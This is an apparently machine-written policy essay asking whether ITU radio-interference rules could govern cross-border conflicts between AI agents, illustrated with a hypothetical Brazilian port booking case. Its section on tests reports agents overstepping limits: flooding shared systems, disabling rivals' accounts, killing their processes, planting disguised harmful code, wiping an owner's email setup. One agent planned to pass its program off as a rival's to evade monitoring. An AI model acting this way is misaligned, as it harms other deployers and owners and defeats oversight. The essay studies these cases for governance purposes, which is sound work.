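# Governing harmful interference between autonomous AI agents operating across jurisdictions

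## How countries share the radio spectrum, and what AI agents are

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, taking actions over many steps with little human direction. People and companies now use agents to search, book, buy and edit on websites and services that belong to somebody else, often in another country. Agents working for different people encounter each other there and can obstruct one another without anyone intending it.

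Governments have faced a similar problem with radio since 1906. They deal with it through a treaty, an international register of who may transmit what, rules about who has to give way, and a complaints procedure. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, runs most of this. It is unclear how much of this system would work for AI agents. No published work seems to make the full comparison, so much of it has to be inference.

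### Why radio needs rules between countries

A radio receiver picks up whatever reaches its antenna on the frequency in use. When two transmitters within range share a frequency, the receiver gets the sum of both signals, and the listener may lose both. The ITU's short guide *Radio Interference* defines interference as any loss of quality or information that unwanted energy causes at the receiver. A little interference is normal, and engineers allow for it by making the wanted signal somewhat stronger than it would need to be without interference. The law mainly concerns harmful interference, roughly the kind that endangers a safety service such as air navigation or seriously disrupts a service that follows the rules.

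No country can fix radio interference alone. A government can license every transmitter on its own soil and still lose a television channel to interference from a mast just over the border. The ITU's *Harmful Interference / Infringement* notes that managing spectrum is a sovereign matter for each member, but radio waves cross borders. Satellites make the problem worse because a single beam can interfere with radio services in every country it covers.

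In 1906, 29 states met in Berlin and signed a convention whose main principle, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), was that ships and coast stations had to exchange messages with one another. An annex to the convention contained the first international rules on wireless telegraphy. Later conferences expanded the annex into the Radio Regulations, and the ITU's 2024 edition runs to four volumes.

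### Who does what in the radio system

The rights and duties belong to governments. A broadcaster or satellite company acts through its administration, the ITU's term for the public body that represents a country in radio matters. In the United Kingdom, that is the communications regulator, Ofcom. The ITU's constitution requires each state to follow the rules at its own stations and to impose them on the operators it authorises, as the ITU's *Harmful Interference (Terrestrial Services)* (2020) sets out. So if a broadcaster in Kenya drowned out one in Tanzania, Tanzania's administration would complain to Kenya's, which would have to deal with the broadcaster.

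The rules are in the Radio Regulations, a treaty that binds every ITU member state. It divides the spectrum from 8.3 kHz to 3,000 GHz into bands and, as the ITU explains, allocates them among more than forty kinds of radio service. Governments revise the treaty at World Radiocommunication Conferences, which the ITU holds every four years. The next is in Shanghai in 2027, according to the ITU's *Administrative Regulations Collection*. A technology that needs a new rule may therefore wait years for it, which is tolerable for satellites but seems much less so for software.

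Between conferences, the ITU's Radiocommunication Bureau does this work. A frequency assignment is an administration's authorisation for a station to use a frequency under stated conditions. The administration generally has to notify the Bureau of an assignment that could cause harmful interference in another country. The Bureau checks the notice against the treaty, publishes it and, if it conforms, records it in the Master International Frequency Register, or Master Register. Other governments must then recognise the recorded assignment by taking it into account when they make their own, but the recording does not confer ownership of the frequency.

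The Master Register also omits many transmitters. *Registration of Frequency Assignments in the ITU Master International Frequency Register (MIFR)* (2025), an Asia-Pacific Telecommunity guide for South Asian regulators, lists what governments must not notify to the ITU, including amateur stations and most ship and mobile stations, such as individual phones. Because a company can copy an AI agent by the thousand, anyone designing a register for agents would similarly have to decide which ones to leave out.

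When two countries have a dispute over interference, the operators are supposed to try to settle it first, and then their administrations. If that fails, either government can ask the Bureau for help. The Bureau first checks the international status of the two assignments, then investigates the cause and sends both sides its recommendations. Cases it cannot settle go to the Radio Regulations Board, twelve part-time experts whom the member states elect by region but who do not represent their countries. According to the ITU, only member states can bring matters to the Board, a government that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the next conference, and the Board cannot impose sanctions. The procedure therefore relies mostly on the "utmost goodwill and mutual assistance" that the treaty calls on members to show in these cases.

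### One satellite network, from filing to operation

OneWeb, a company that planned to sell internet access from about 650 satellites in low orbit, is an example of how this process works. The UK filed OneWeb's system with the ITU. A filing describes the planned network and gives it a place in the queue, based on the filing's date. TMF Associates' *me first* (2016), a satellite analyst's blog post, quotes the Canadian operator Telesat as saying that OneWeb's earliest priority in one of the bands it needed dated from 18 January 2015. Telesat had its own filing dated 6 January 2015, and it cited that and an older one when it asked the American regulator to turn OneWeb away. The next step after filing is coordination, in which the newcomer's administration seeks agreement from those whose systems the network might affect. An operator then has seven years to start using the frequencies, under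 the rules that Ofcom's *Updates to Procedures for the management of satellite filings* (2026) describes. OneWeb launched its first six satellites in February 2019 and kept them transmitting in the right orbit for more than 90 days. By August, those six of the planned 650 had been enough to meet what Seal (2019), in *OneWeb Claims a Win in Internet Space Race With Musk and Bezos*, called the "use-it-or-lose-it" conditions. Fenwick (2019), in *OneWeb brings its Ku- and Ka-band spectrum into use*, reported that the UK could then complete the notification and registration, which confirmed the company's priority rights to more than 6 GHz of spectrum.

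Ofcom (2026) notes that it does not license satellites, because British wireless law does not extend to spacecraft in orbit. It still files them with the ITU if the applicant is a company or organisation registered or headquartered in the UK or one of its associated territories. The UK thus answers internationally for equipment outside its territory because of its link to the organisation behind that equipment.

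### What an AI agent is, and who stands behind it

Today's agents are large language models, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, with additions that Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, describes as memory and tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. A model can draft an email without tools, but it needs them to send the email, place an order or move money.

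Stein distinguishes three properties that people often confuse. Autonomy is how far an agent gets without someone stepping in, and it depends on configuration. The same coding agent can ask for approval at every step or carry out a long series of actions from a single instruction. Goal complexity is how well an agent can break a broad objective into steps and keep to the plan over time, which depends mostly on the model and its memory. The action space is the set of things an agent's tools let it do in the world. An agent with a tool for one airline's booking system has a small action space, while one that controls a web browser can try nearly anything a person at a keyboard could.

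An engineer can work out whom a radio transmitter will disturb from its frequency, power level and location. An agent is harder to describe in advance because it chooses its steps as it goes. Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out in a 2025 essay that the same input does not always produce the same output, so even the people running an agent may not know which actions it will take.

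Each agent depends on several parties. The deployer is the person or organisation that starts the agent and for whom it acts. Suppliers provide the parts. One company trains the model, another may write the tools, and a third may rent out the computers. The host system is the website, market, code repository or other service where agents from different deployers interact, and it has its own operator.

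These parties may be in different countries. For example, a shop owner in Denmark might use an agent built on an American model, running in an Irish data centre, to buy stock on a Japanese marketplace. That involves four countries, and the developers of the agent's tools and the rival buyers with agents on the same marketplace may be in others. If the agent misbehaves, the harm appears in Japan, the instruction came from Denmark, the records of what the agent did may be in Ireland, and the people best able to change its general behaviour work in the United States.

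When several countries are involved, radio law makes one government responsible. The equivalent for an AI agent would be a sponsoring state, which would answer internationally for the agent as a government does for the radio stations it licenses. No state has accepted that role for AI agents in general. The deployer's home state is the natural first candidate, because the deployer chose the agent's goal and the state can reach the deployer through its courts. This is an inference from radio practice, where Ofcom files for British companies wherever their satellites are. There is also a case for the model developer's state, which could get thousands of agents corrected at once.

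### How much agents do on other people's systems

The best evidence on what agents are equipped to do comes from Stein's study of 177,436 publicly available tools created between November 2024 and February 2026. All of them used the Model Context Protocol, the most common open standard for connecting agents to outside services. Over that period, the share of use going to action tools, which change things rather than just read them, rose from 27% to 65%. About half of the use was in the United States and a fifth in Western Europe. China's share is less certain, because the study gives it as 5% in one place and 11% in another.

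Stein measured use by counting downloads and could not see whether anyone ran a tool after downloading it. The breakdown by country covers only part of the data. About 90% of downloads were for software development, where an action may only involve editing a file on the deployer's own machine. So the study is good evidence that agents increasingly have the means to act, but weaker evidence about how often they act on a stranger's system in another country.

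Web traffic data comes closer to answering that question, but the headline figures cover all bots, and most bots are not agents in the sense used here. Bots made 57.6% of web requests in June 2026, according to IBM's *The web's top user?*, which uses figures from Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. In Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026), 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose the company could identify were made to collect text for training AI models. "User action" crawling, in which an AI system visits a site because a person has just asked it something, is a more relevant measure. Cloudflare (2025) reported that it grew more than fifteenfold during 2025. But Akamai, a competitor of Cloudflare, recorded a rise in AI bot traffic at the end of 2025 and a fall in the agentic part of it, a result its own analysts called odd.

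Agents clearly act on other people's systems, probably much more than they did two years ago. Nobody has a reliable count, and none of these sources measures how much of the activity crosses a border. There is also little record of damage caused by the sheer number of agents. Stein mentions that agents could flood government websites or emergency lines meant for people, but judged in March 2026 that such risks were mostly theoretical and had not yet materialised. The SIPRI essay cites a precedent from an older kind of software, the "flash crash" of 2010, when high-frequency trading programs reacting to one another contributed to a 15-minute fall in the American stock market that cost about a trillion dollars.

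### Truck slots at a Brazilian port

In a hypothetical case, a container terminal in Brazil sells truck slots through an online interface that can answer 100 requests a second. Each slot lets one truck in to collect or deliver a container at a set time. Three freight firms, in Germany, Singapore and Kenya, each use an agent to book slots. The German and Kenyan agents run on an American model and the Singaporean one on a Chinese model, so the case involves six countries, or more if the data centres are elsewhere.

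On a quiet day, each of the three agents sends 20 requests a second, and the terminal answers all 60. Before a holiday, slots run short and each agent checks more often, sending 50 requests a second. The terminal now receives 150 requests a second but can answer only 100. If the agents repeat every failed request a second later, on top of their new ones, the terminal receives 200 requests in the next second, 250 in the one after, and 600 by the tenth, when it answers only one in six. This happens without any agent breaking into a system or lying. If the Kenyan agent gives up sooner than the other two, the Kenyan firm's containers sit in the yard and the firm pays for storage.

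The terminal owns the interface, whereas nobody owns the spectrum, so it could limit each customer to 30 requests a second on its own. That would solve the easy version of the problem, but it would not help much if one firm opened ten accounts, or if the terminal was content to sell to whoever sent the most requests. The Kenyan firm could then ask its government for help, but Kenya would have no register of the other agents, no agreed measure of how much obstruction is too much, and no clear way to tell whether to write to Germany, Singapore, the United States or China. For radio, governments have ways of handling each of these problems, though some work badly. Which parts of the radio regime would help these firms and their governments?

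## What counts as harmful interference between AI agents

Before Kenya could complain on behalf of its freight firm, someone would have to decide whether the firm has grounds for a complaint. Its agent waited longer than usual and missed some truck slots. People buying concert tickets also wait and miss out, and governments don't complain to each other about that. Radio law sorts interference into grades. Operators have to tolerate most of it, and the complaint procedure is for the worst grade.

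### Four grades of interference

The Radio Regulations define the terms in Nos. 1.166 to 1.169. Interference (No. 1.166) covers any loss at the receiver, even a faint hiss behind a voice. Permissible interference (No. 1.167) stays within numerical limits set by the treaty, an ITU recommendation or a special agreement. Accepted interference (No. 1.168) is stronger than permissible interference, but two or more administrations have agreed to tolerate it "without prejudice to other administrations". Governments use these last two terms when they coordinate their frequency assignments.

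The ITU Radio Regulations (No. 1.169) define harmful interference as interference that puts radionavigation or another safety service at risk, or that "seriously degrades, obstructs, or repeatedly interrupts" any other radio service that complies with the Regulations. The definition therefore depends on the effect of the interference, its severity, and whether the affected service qualifies for protection.

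The effect of interference is what happens to the victim's service, whatever the sender intended. The ITU notes that harmful interference can be accidental or intentional, so a government can complain without proving a motive.

In the ITU definition, "seriously" modifies "degrades" and "repeatedly" modifies "interrupts", so a slight loss of quality or one short break in an ordinary service does not count as harmful interference. Safety services get much stronger protection, which the ITU calls absolute. Interference that endangers their functioning is harmful even if it has not yet degraded or interrupted them.

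*The Untold History of "Harmful Interference"* (Tenhula and Frank, 2025) cites the lawyer David Leive, who pointed out in 1970 that interference is not harmful if the station suffering it is itself breaking the Regulations. A pirate broadcaster therefore has no claim, however badly a neighbouring station disrupts its signal. Whether harmful interference has occurred is thus partly a legal question, which measurements cannot settle. As worded, this condition seems to apply only to ordinary services, not safety services, though Leive stated it generally.

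### Vague or flexible

Critics have called the definition cryptic, vague and amorphous, and blame it for delaying new wireless technology. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, conceded part of this in 2009, observing that the definition does not specify how much degradation, or how many interruptions over what period, would be harmful.

The people who negotiated the wording also disagreed about what it meant. Small groups of technical experts wrote the first version in 1947 and revised it in 1959 and 1979, mostly without much debate. Tenhula and Frank recount that at the 1979 conference, Iraq's delegate thought the gap between permissible and harmful interference was too wide and wanted something in between. The British delegate strongly opposed any change. The French delegate and the chairman of the drafting group both took "harmful" to mean catastrophic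 interference that stops transmission entirely. That is much stricter than the text, which requires only serious degradation.

The defence is that no single numerical limit would suit every service. George Codding, a historian of the ITU, explained in 1955 that most radio links carry some background noise, and how much is too much depends on the use. A telegraph operator can work through noise until it destroys the message, while people listening to music complain as soon as the notes sound wrong. The FCC has written its own variants of the definition for particular services. Its 2024 rules for space launches leave out the words "seriously" and "repeatedly" and cover any emission that "specifically degrades, obstructs, or interrupts" the service.

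In 2002, a task force at the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) defended the flexible standard but proposed adding a general numerical limit on the total interference a receiver should expect, measured as "interference temperature". The FCC opened an inquiry into the proposal in 2003 and closed the proceeding in 2007.

Tenhula and Frank mildly agree with the defenders. They think the definition works tolerably if the parties prove each element, as lawyers do in negligence or nuisance cases. A loose definition also seems better than none. The earlier 1938 regulations used the word "interference" more than 75 times without defining it, and Tenhula and Frank think this lack of clarity, along with the world war, contributed to the collapse of international radio regulation.

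This defence is weaker for AI agents, at least at first. Judges can work with a word like "nuisance" because they can compare a new case with centuries of decided ones. No court has decided a case about agents crowding each other out, and a deployer setting its agent's request rate needs a numerical limit before the agent starts.

### The 6% trigger for satellites

The ITU does have a figure for satellites, but it applies at a much earlier stage. Every receiver has some noise of its own, which engineers measure as a temperature in kelvins because warm objects give off radio noise in proportion to their temperature. Appendix 8 of the Radio Regulations, which the ITU applies to satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator, treats an interfering signal as extra noise of this kind. Two networks must coordinate when one raises the apparent noise temperature of the other's whole link,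 *T*, by more than 6% (Δ*T*/*T* > 6%).

The appendix includes a worked example with two identical satellite networks whose satellites appear 5 degrees apart in the sky. Stray signals from the other network's ground station raise the noise at the satellite by 145 K. About 3.2% of that reaches the receiving station on the ground, adding 4.6 K there. The other satellite's downward signal adds another 3.6 K. The total is 8.2 K, or 7.8% of the link's 105 K noise temperature. The two networks must coordinate because this exceeds the 6.3 K threshold.

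A result of 7.8% does not mean that the interference is harmful. A 6% rise in noise lowers the ratio of signal to noise by only about a quarter of a decibel. The ITU's *Procedure for determining if coordination is required between geostationary-satellite networks* (1992) treats interference at or below the trigger as permissible, whatever kind of signal the networks use, and calls for a detailed calculation during coordination for anything above it. The first test is deliberately crude and assumes the worst-placed ground stations, so that it catches nearly every pair of networks that might have a problem. The 6% trigger still seems to stand, since governments did not revise Appendix 8 in the ITU's *World Radiocommunication Conference 2023 (WRC-23) Final Acts* (2024).

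The radio system sets a low numerical threshold for when operators must talk, and a much higher one, defined in words, for when a government can complain. The same split would probably suit AI agents. Deployers would have an early warning they can compute, and nobody would have to put an exact number on "seriously".

### Why Coase thought the question was badly put

All of this assumes that one side interferes and the other suffers. The economist Ronald Coase challenged this assumption in *The Federal Communications Commission* (1959) and *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In one of his examples, an English case from 1879, a confectioner had run noisy machinery in his kitchen for many years when the doctor next door built a consulting room against the kitchen wall. The doctor could not work with the noise, and the court ordered the confectioner to stop. Coase argued that the harm was reciprocal.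 It arose only because both men wanted to use the same spot in incompatible ways, and protecting the doctor meant harming the confectioner.

He thought the same was true of two radio stations on one frequency, where silencing either helps the other. He therefore argued that regulators should aim for the most valuable use of the spectrum, even if that leaves more interference than strict rules would. He added that if the parties could bargain at no cost, they would reach the most valuable arrangement themselves, whoever held the right at the start, as long as the law made clear who held it.

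This is a problem for the Kenyan firm in the Brazilian port case. If the German agent has to send fewer requests so that the Kenyan one can get through, the German firm loses slots. The delay alone does not show which agent should hold back.

Under Coase's argument, somebody still has to decide who holds the right to begin with, and this determines who pays whom. Coase himself stressed that bargaining is rarely free, and where it costs too much, the initial allocation tends to remain. Three software agents could in principle negotiate in seconds, but their deployers would first need to identify one another and trust each other to keep a bargain. Comparing value in money also favours whoever can pay more, which a government answering for a small exporter may not accept. The radio treaty sets the initial allocation by law, partly by requiring the victim to follow the rules.

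The argument hardly applies to one kind of obstruction. When three agents flood an interface with repeated requests that mostly fail, all three would get answers sooner if they all sent fewer, and no valuable use would be lost.

### A definition for AI agents

No treaty seems to define harmful interference for AI agents. One could adapt No. 1.169 along these lines:

*Harmful interference between AI agents is an effect of one or more agents' actions that endangers a service on which people's safety depends, or that seriously degrades, obstructs or repeatedly interrupts the use of a host system by another deployer's agent that is following the rules there. Merely losing something that was open to both does not count.*

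The definition includes "one or more" because crowding often has no single source. "Another deployer's" excludes cases where a company's own agents interfere with each other, since the company can resolve those itself. The last sentence excludes ordinary competition.

The meaning of "seriously" would have to depend on the host system, as it depends on the service in radio. A one-second delay does not harm a freight firm on a quiet day, but on the day before a holiday, when other agents take any cancelled slot within half a second, it can keep the firm from ever getting one. A hospital's booking system or an emergency line would fall under the safety part of the definition, which requires only danger. Governments would have to agree on a list of such services in advance, because otherwise any deployer could claim to run one.

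The condition "following the rules there" is harder to apply. A radio operator's rules are in a treaty that is the same for everyone, but an agent's rules come mostly from the host system, whose owner writes them and can change them at short notice. If a website banned all automated visitors in its small print, every agent on it would lose protection. That might be right if the site enforces the ban, but it seems wrong if the site accepts payments from agents and keeps the ban to invoke later. It would make sense to count only rules that the host publishes and applies to everyone.

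The condition could also disqualify victims for trivial breaches. Suppose the terminal allows 30 requests a second and the Kenyan agent sends 31. If Germany could dismiss the complaint for that reason, the condition would mostly help whoever had the better lawyers. A fairer version would disqualify a victim only for breaches that contributed to the interference. Safety services should be exempt entirely, since patients should not lose an ambulance because their hospital exceeded a request limit.

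### How a small addition can cause most of the delay

The port also shows why a percentage of the kind used for satellites would not carry over directly. Suppose the terminal handles requests one at a time, 100 a second on average, and that they arrive at random. For the simplest such queue, the standard result is

mean delay = 1 / (capacity − load)

with the delay in seconds, and capacity and load in requests per second. The delay includes the time it takes to handle the request itself.

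| Load (requests a second) | Mean delay (seconds) | Extra load that raises the delay by 6% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 2.8 requests a second |
| 80 | 0.05 | 1.1 requests a second |
| 95 | 0.2 | one request every 3.5 seconds |
| 99 | 1 | one request every 18 seconds |

The delay grows by 0.95 seconds as the load rises from 80 to 99. The first 15 extra requests add 0.15 seconds and the last four add 0.8.

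Radio noise is simpler because the strengths of unrelated signals add up. A signal that raises the noise by 8.2 K does so whether or not others are present. At the terminal, an agent's effect depends on the existing load, so the same agent can be harmless at dawn but cause severe delays at noon. A trigger based on the number of requests would therefore be misleading. A 6% rise in load from 50 requests a second hardly changes the delay, but a 6% rise from 93 makes it about five times as long.

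The delay that other users experience would be a better trigger. Even then, a 6% threshold is too strict for a busy hour, when one request every 18 seconds would set it off and every agent would have to coordinate with every other. A fixed delay, such as a tenth of a second, would probably work better. The host could set it, since only the host sees all the traffic.

The formula also does not show which agent is to blame. If the Kenyan agent arrives last and raises the load from 95 to 99 requests a second, it seems to have caused 0.8 seconds of delay. Yet the German agent could give everyone the same relief by dropping four of its own requests, which illustrates Coase's point that harm is reciprocal. Now suppose each of the three firms sends 33 requests a second, for a total of 99. Removing any one of them cuts the delay from 1 second to 0.03. By that measure, each firm is responsible for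 97% of the delay, and the three shares add up to 291%. One can divide the blame equally, by volume or by order of arrival, but choosing among these methods requires a judgment about fairness.

Satellite engineers faced this problem long ago and set separate limits for noise from one source and from all sources combined. Under the ITU's figures for new networks carrying analogue telephone calls, noise from any one other satellite network could reach 800 picowatts, and noise from all of them combined could reach 2,500 if the network did not reuse its own frequencies. Four networks producing 750 picowatts each would all meet the individual limit, but their total of 3,000 would exceed the combined one. Governments were still addressing the problem at the ITU's 2023 conference, where they revised Resolution 76, which concerns the combined signal strength of several low-orbit satellite systems,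 according to the ITU's text of the conference decisions.

The terminal would have the same problem. A limit of 30 requests a second per firm holds three firms to a total of 90, with a mean delay of 0.1 seconds. If a fourth firm also uses its full allowance, the load rises to 120 and the queue grows without end, even though no firm has exceeded its limit. The host also needs a limit on the total and a way to reduce each firm's share when another joins.

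### What agents have done to each other in tests

Agents have produced this kind of overload in an experiment. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they soon wrote small background programs that each requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. Two dozen of these programs could send that many requests in an hour.

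These figures measure wasted requests, not necessarily lost work, because the system might have had room for few more jobs anyway. If the agents belong to different deployers, this still looks like harmful interference under the working definition. They obstructed each other badly, though they apparently broke no rule about how often to ask. Each agent was harmed and also contributed to the harm, so a complaint against any one of them would achieve little. The system lacked a common limit on how often agents could make requests.

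The test also suggests that the delay formula underestimates delays. The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, but copies of one model tend to do the same thing at the same time. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started together gave their branch of a software project the same name. If agents react to a newly opened slot in the same way, their requests will come in bursts, causing longer delays than the average load would suggest. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different companies' models.

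A second experiment was about conflict over a goal. Anthropic put three copies of the same model on separate virtual machines and told them to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different target language. The program ran on a fourth machine, and the copies started with no information about each other. They had four hours per episode, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

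The agents of every model soon treated the others' changes as deliberate obstruction and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's user accounts, wrote scripts that found and killed rival processes in a loop, and planted harmful code that looked like another agent's work. Anthropic sorted the endings into force (one agent locks out the rest), passivity (all but one give up), truce (all agree to a way out) and no settlement. The models differed a great deal:

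- With Mythos 5, 98% of the episodes ended in a truce.
- With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled, and dozens were still unresolved after four hours.
- Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

The figure for Mythos 5 is less reassuring than it looks. In some episodes with that model and with Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out before reversing this and making peace. A truce also left at least two of the three rewriting tasks unfinished, since the program could end up in only one language. In several episodes the agents held a performance contest to choose the language.

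The obstruction was certainly serious, but the radio-law definition protects only a victim that follows the rules, and after a few rounds of sabotage none of the three agents did. Only the agent that was sabotaged first would have a clean claim, and only if the records showed who started, which they might not. In one episode, an agent running on Opus 4.6 planned to make its version of the program identify itself as a rival's, so that the rival's monitoring script would leave it alone. It might be better to treat each act of sabotage separately and deny protection only to an agent that was itself sabotaging others at the time.

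Coase's point applies in full here, because the three tasks could not all succeed and whichever agent finished would have obstructed the others. An outsider can still judge each agent's method. An agent that notices the conflict and asks a person to resolve it delays the others, but few host systems would allow it to disable their accounts.

Anthropic made the tasks incompatible on purpose, so the results do not show how often such conflicts will occur. All the agents were versions of Claude, and those in the same episode were identical. They could also lock each other out of a shared machine, which customers of a port terminal cannot do. Anthropic states that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the experiment, but does not say how often that behaviour occurred.

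*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a less controlled setting. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to break six agents that had their own email accounts, a shared chat server and control of their own virtual machines. Four ran on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus. The researchers wanted to show which failures are possible and did not estimate how common they are.

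In one case, a researcher told two agents to answer each other's messages and always add a question. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. That is about as much text as a short novel, and the definition of harmful interference should not cover it. The same requests also led agents to start background programs with no instruction to stop, which is more worrying because such a program can use up the capacity of an owner's machine long after everyone has forgotten about it.

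Other cases were plainly serious. An agent agreed to keep a stranger's secret, found it had no tool for deleting the email that contained the secret, and wiped its whole local email setup with the stranger's approval. The agent's owner had to reinstall the setup, and the secret was still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. Another researcher complained to the same agent about a breach of privacy and rejected each remedy it offered, until it agreed to leave the server and stopped answering uninvolved people. Neither incident involved overload, so a definition based only on traffic and delay would exclude both, which is a reason to keep the broad word "obstructs". But both began with a person pressuring an agent, so they are borderline cases of interference "between AI agents".

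The most useful episode for anyone assigning blame happened by accident, before the planned test of the nine-day exchange. Shapira and colleagues saw two agents keep messaging each other until their owner panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents to continue every few messages. In a different test, an agent mistook its own messages for a twin's for about six minutes. If an owner with full access can misjudge the cause, a government that sees only the damage abroad will need better records than these.

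### Competition, attack and collusion

If the German agent takes the last slot before the holiday, the Kenyan firm has lost to competition, because the terminal opened the slot to both. This is true even if the German agent wins every time because it is faster. Cases are harder to classify when the way an agent wins slots also delays others. For example, the Singaporean agent might check for cancelled slots 50 times a second, which wins it more slots but slows down everyone else's requests.

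When an agent repeatedly polls a terminal for cancelled slots, winning those slots is competition, but the delay that the polling causes is interference. One way to separate the two is to ask whether the firm using the agent could compete without the extra requests. If the terminal offers a waiting list and the agent polls anyway, the delay serves no purpose that the terminal recognises. If polling is the only way to get a cancelled slot, the fault is mostly in how the terminal sells them, and governments should probably not intervene until the terminal has had a chance to change its system.

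The definition includes deliberate attacks, just as the radio definition includes deliberate jamming. This helps because traffic often does not reveal the sender's motive. A researcher in *Agents of Chaos* knocked out an agent's mail server with little more than ten emails, each with an attachment of about 10 megabytes, which a careless colleague could have sent. Intent matters afterwards, because a firm that made a mistake will usually fix it once told, whereas an attacker will not.

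But agents can also attack when no person meant them to. A Danish company might tell its agent to keep a shared program in one language, and the agent might lock out a Japanese company's agent, much as Anthropic's agent did. Criminal law on computer misuse usually depends on what a person intended, and nobody in Denmark intended this. Under the working definition, Japan could still ask Denmark to have the attack stopped, and neither government would need to establish whether the software had intentions. Whether the Danish company should also pay for the damage would depend on how carefully it had set up the agent.

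Collusion is almost the opposite of interference, since the agents cooperate in a way that harms someone else, as when Anthropic's agents fixed prices. But the cure for interference looks similar from outside. If the German and Singaporean agents agree to take turns so that they stop slowing each other down, they have coordinated as a radio regulator would want. If they instead agree that one firm gets the morning slots and the other the afternoon slots, they have divided a market, which is a matter for competition law. The Kenyan agent then finds nothing left to book, even though the terminal responds to it immediately.

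An agreement about request rates can also hurt the Kenyan firm. Under the definition of accepted interference, two administrations may tolerate more interference from each other than the normal limits allow, but not at the expense of a third. Suppose the two firms' agreement keeps the total load at 80 requests a second. The Kenyan agent's requests still take about 0.05 seconds, so the Kenyan firm has no grounds for complaint. If the two firms tolerate more delay from each other and let the load rise to 95, the Kenyan agent's requests take four times as long, even though the Kenyan firm never agreed to the extra delay.

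## Declaring a system before it operates

In the Brazilian port case, Kenya had no way to find out which other agents were using the terminal or which governments were responsible for them. With satellites, a government can look this up. Operators have to describe their systems to the ITU through an administration, usually years before launch, and the Bureau uses the description to work out who might suffer interference.

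### How a satellite gets into the Master Register

A filing consists of the technical data that Appendix 4 of the Radio Regulations requires, such as the orbits, number of satellites, frequencies, transmitting power, antennas and service area. Operators of geostationary satellites, which stay above a fixed point on the equator, must also state how far the satellite may stray, as an Amazon executive explained in the ITU's magazine.

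The procedure depends on the frequency band. *Regulatory procedure for satellite systems not subject to coordination and Earth stations*, by Bureau official Loo (2024), describes the simpler version, for bands where the treaty does not require coordination. In the first step, advance publication, the administration sends its data to the Bureau, which checks that they are complete and publishes them. Other governments then have four months to comment. If one sees a problem, both sides must try to solve it, but the administration declaring the system does not need anyone's agreement before notifying it for recording.

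When the treaty requires coordination, the process starts with a coordination request instead. *Regulatory Process for Satellite Networks/Systems Subject to Coordination* (Karina, 2024) sets out the main steps. The details are in the treaty, which the Dutch government publishes online as the ITU's *Radioreglement 1979* (2023).

1. The administration sends the Bureau a coordination request with the technical data. The seven years for bringing the frequencies into use start here.
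2. The Bureau checks the request against the treaty's table of allocations and its technical limits. It then identifies the administrations and networks that the new system might affect, using tests such as the 6% noise trigger, and publishes the result. It has four months to do this.
3. Other governments have four months to respond. One that disagrees must supply the data on its own assignments that lie behind the objection, along with any suggestions it has for a solution.
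4. The administrations negotiate. If they cannot agree on how much interference is acceptable, either can ask the Bureau for help. They must report any design changes they settle on, which the Bureau publishes.
5. The newcomer's administration notifies the final characteristics, at most three years before use begins. It must also confirm that the satellites have started using the frequencies.
6. The Bureau publishes the notice within two months, examines notices in the order they arrived, and records those that conform to the treaty and have completed coordination.

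A government cannot block a newcomer by ignoring it. In a case between two geostationary networks, the newcomer can ask the Bureau to seek a reply. The Bureau allows 30 days, then sends a reminder and allows 15 more. If the government still does not reply, the treaty treats it as having promised not to complain about interference from the new network and not to interfere with that network. In several other cases, a government that does not reply within four months counts as unaffected. The Board reversed the default for Iran in 2026, and from 28 February the Bureau counted Iran as objecting whenever a filing might affect it. By July, Iran had begun sending comments again, according to the ITU's *Résumé des décisions de la 102ème réunion* (2026).

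A government cannot veto a system by objecting to it either. If talks fail, the newcomer may have to wait until six months after its request to notify the system. The Bureau then calculates the probability of harmful interference and returns the notice if the result is unfavourable. But if the newcomer's administration resubmits the notice and insists, the Bureau must record it, naming the administrations whose assignments led to the unfavourable result. As Karina notes, the newcomer must show that it tried to coordinate and must eliminate any harmful interference that results.

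### What a recording is worth

Under Article 8 of the treaty, a government gains international rights over a frequency by having its assignment recorded in the Master Register, or through a plan that governments have agreed in advance. An assignment that breaks the table of allocations can also be recorded, but only for information. It has no claim to protection, and the ITU explains that its administration must eliminate any harmful interference to a conforming assignment as soon as it learns of the interference. Loo adds that when notifying such an assignment, the administration must confirm that it expects no harmful interference and state what measures it would take to stop any at once.

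A register entry for an AI agent could have similar effects. The deployer of a declared agent that kept to its notice would have a claim to protection from interference, while the deployer of an undeclared one would have to tolerate interference and stop the agent if it disturbed others. Deployers would then have a reason to declare their agents even if nobody could fine them for failing to.

### Fourteen months instead of four

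The treaty allows the Bureau four months to process coordination requests, but in March 2026 it was taking 14, according to the ITU's *Minutes of the 101st meeting of the Radio Regulations Board* (2026). Its other satellite publications were on time. The delay had been shrinking slowly since May 2025.

A hiring freeze, software faults and extra work from the 2023 conference were partly to blame. Governments had also begun to file for enormous systems, including one administration's filing for 200,000 satellites at the end of 2025. The Bureau's director did not expect all of them to be launched, but his staff still had to process the filings.

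The ITU's accounting made this worse. The ITU charges for each filing but can count the fee as income only after publishing the filing. At the end of 2025, about 4.2 million Swiss francs in fees could not yet be counted. According to the ITU, the Bureau had also not yet sent invoices for more than 190 coordination requests from that year, worth roughly another 3.8 million. The backlog therefore delayed income that could have helped clear it. The ITU has since resumed hiring, and its governing council has approved more resources for two years. The Bureau hopes to clear the backlog within 9 to 12 months of the new staff starting work.

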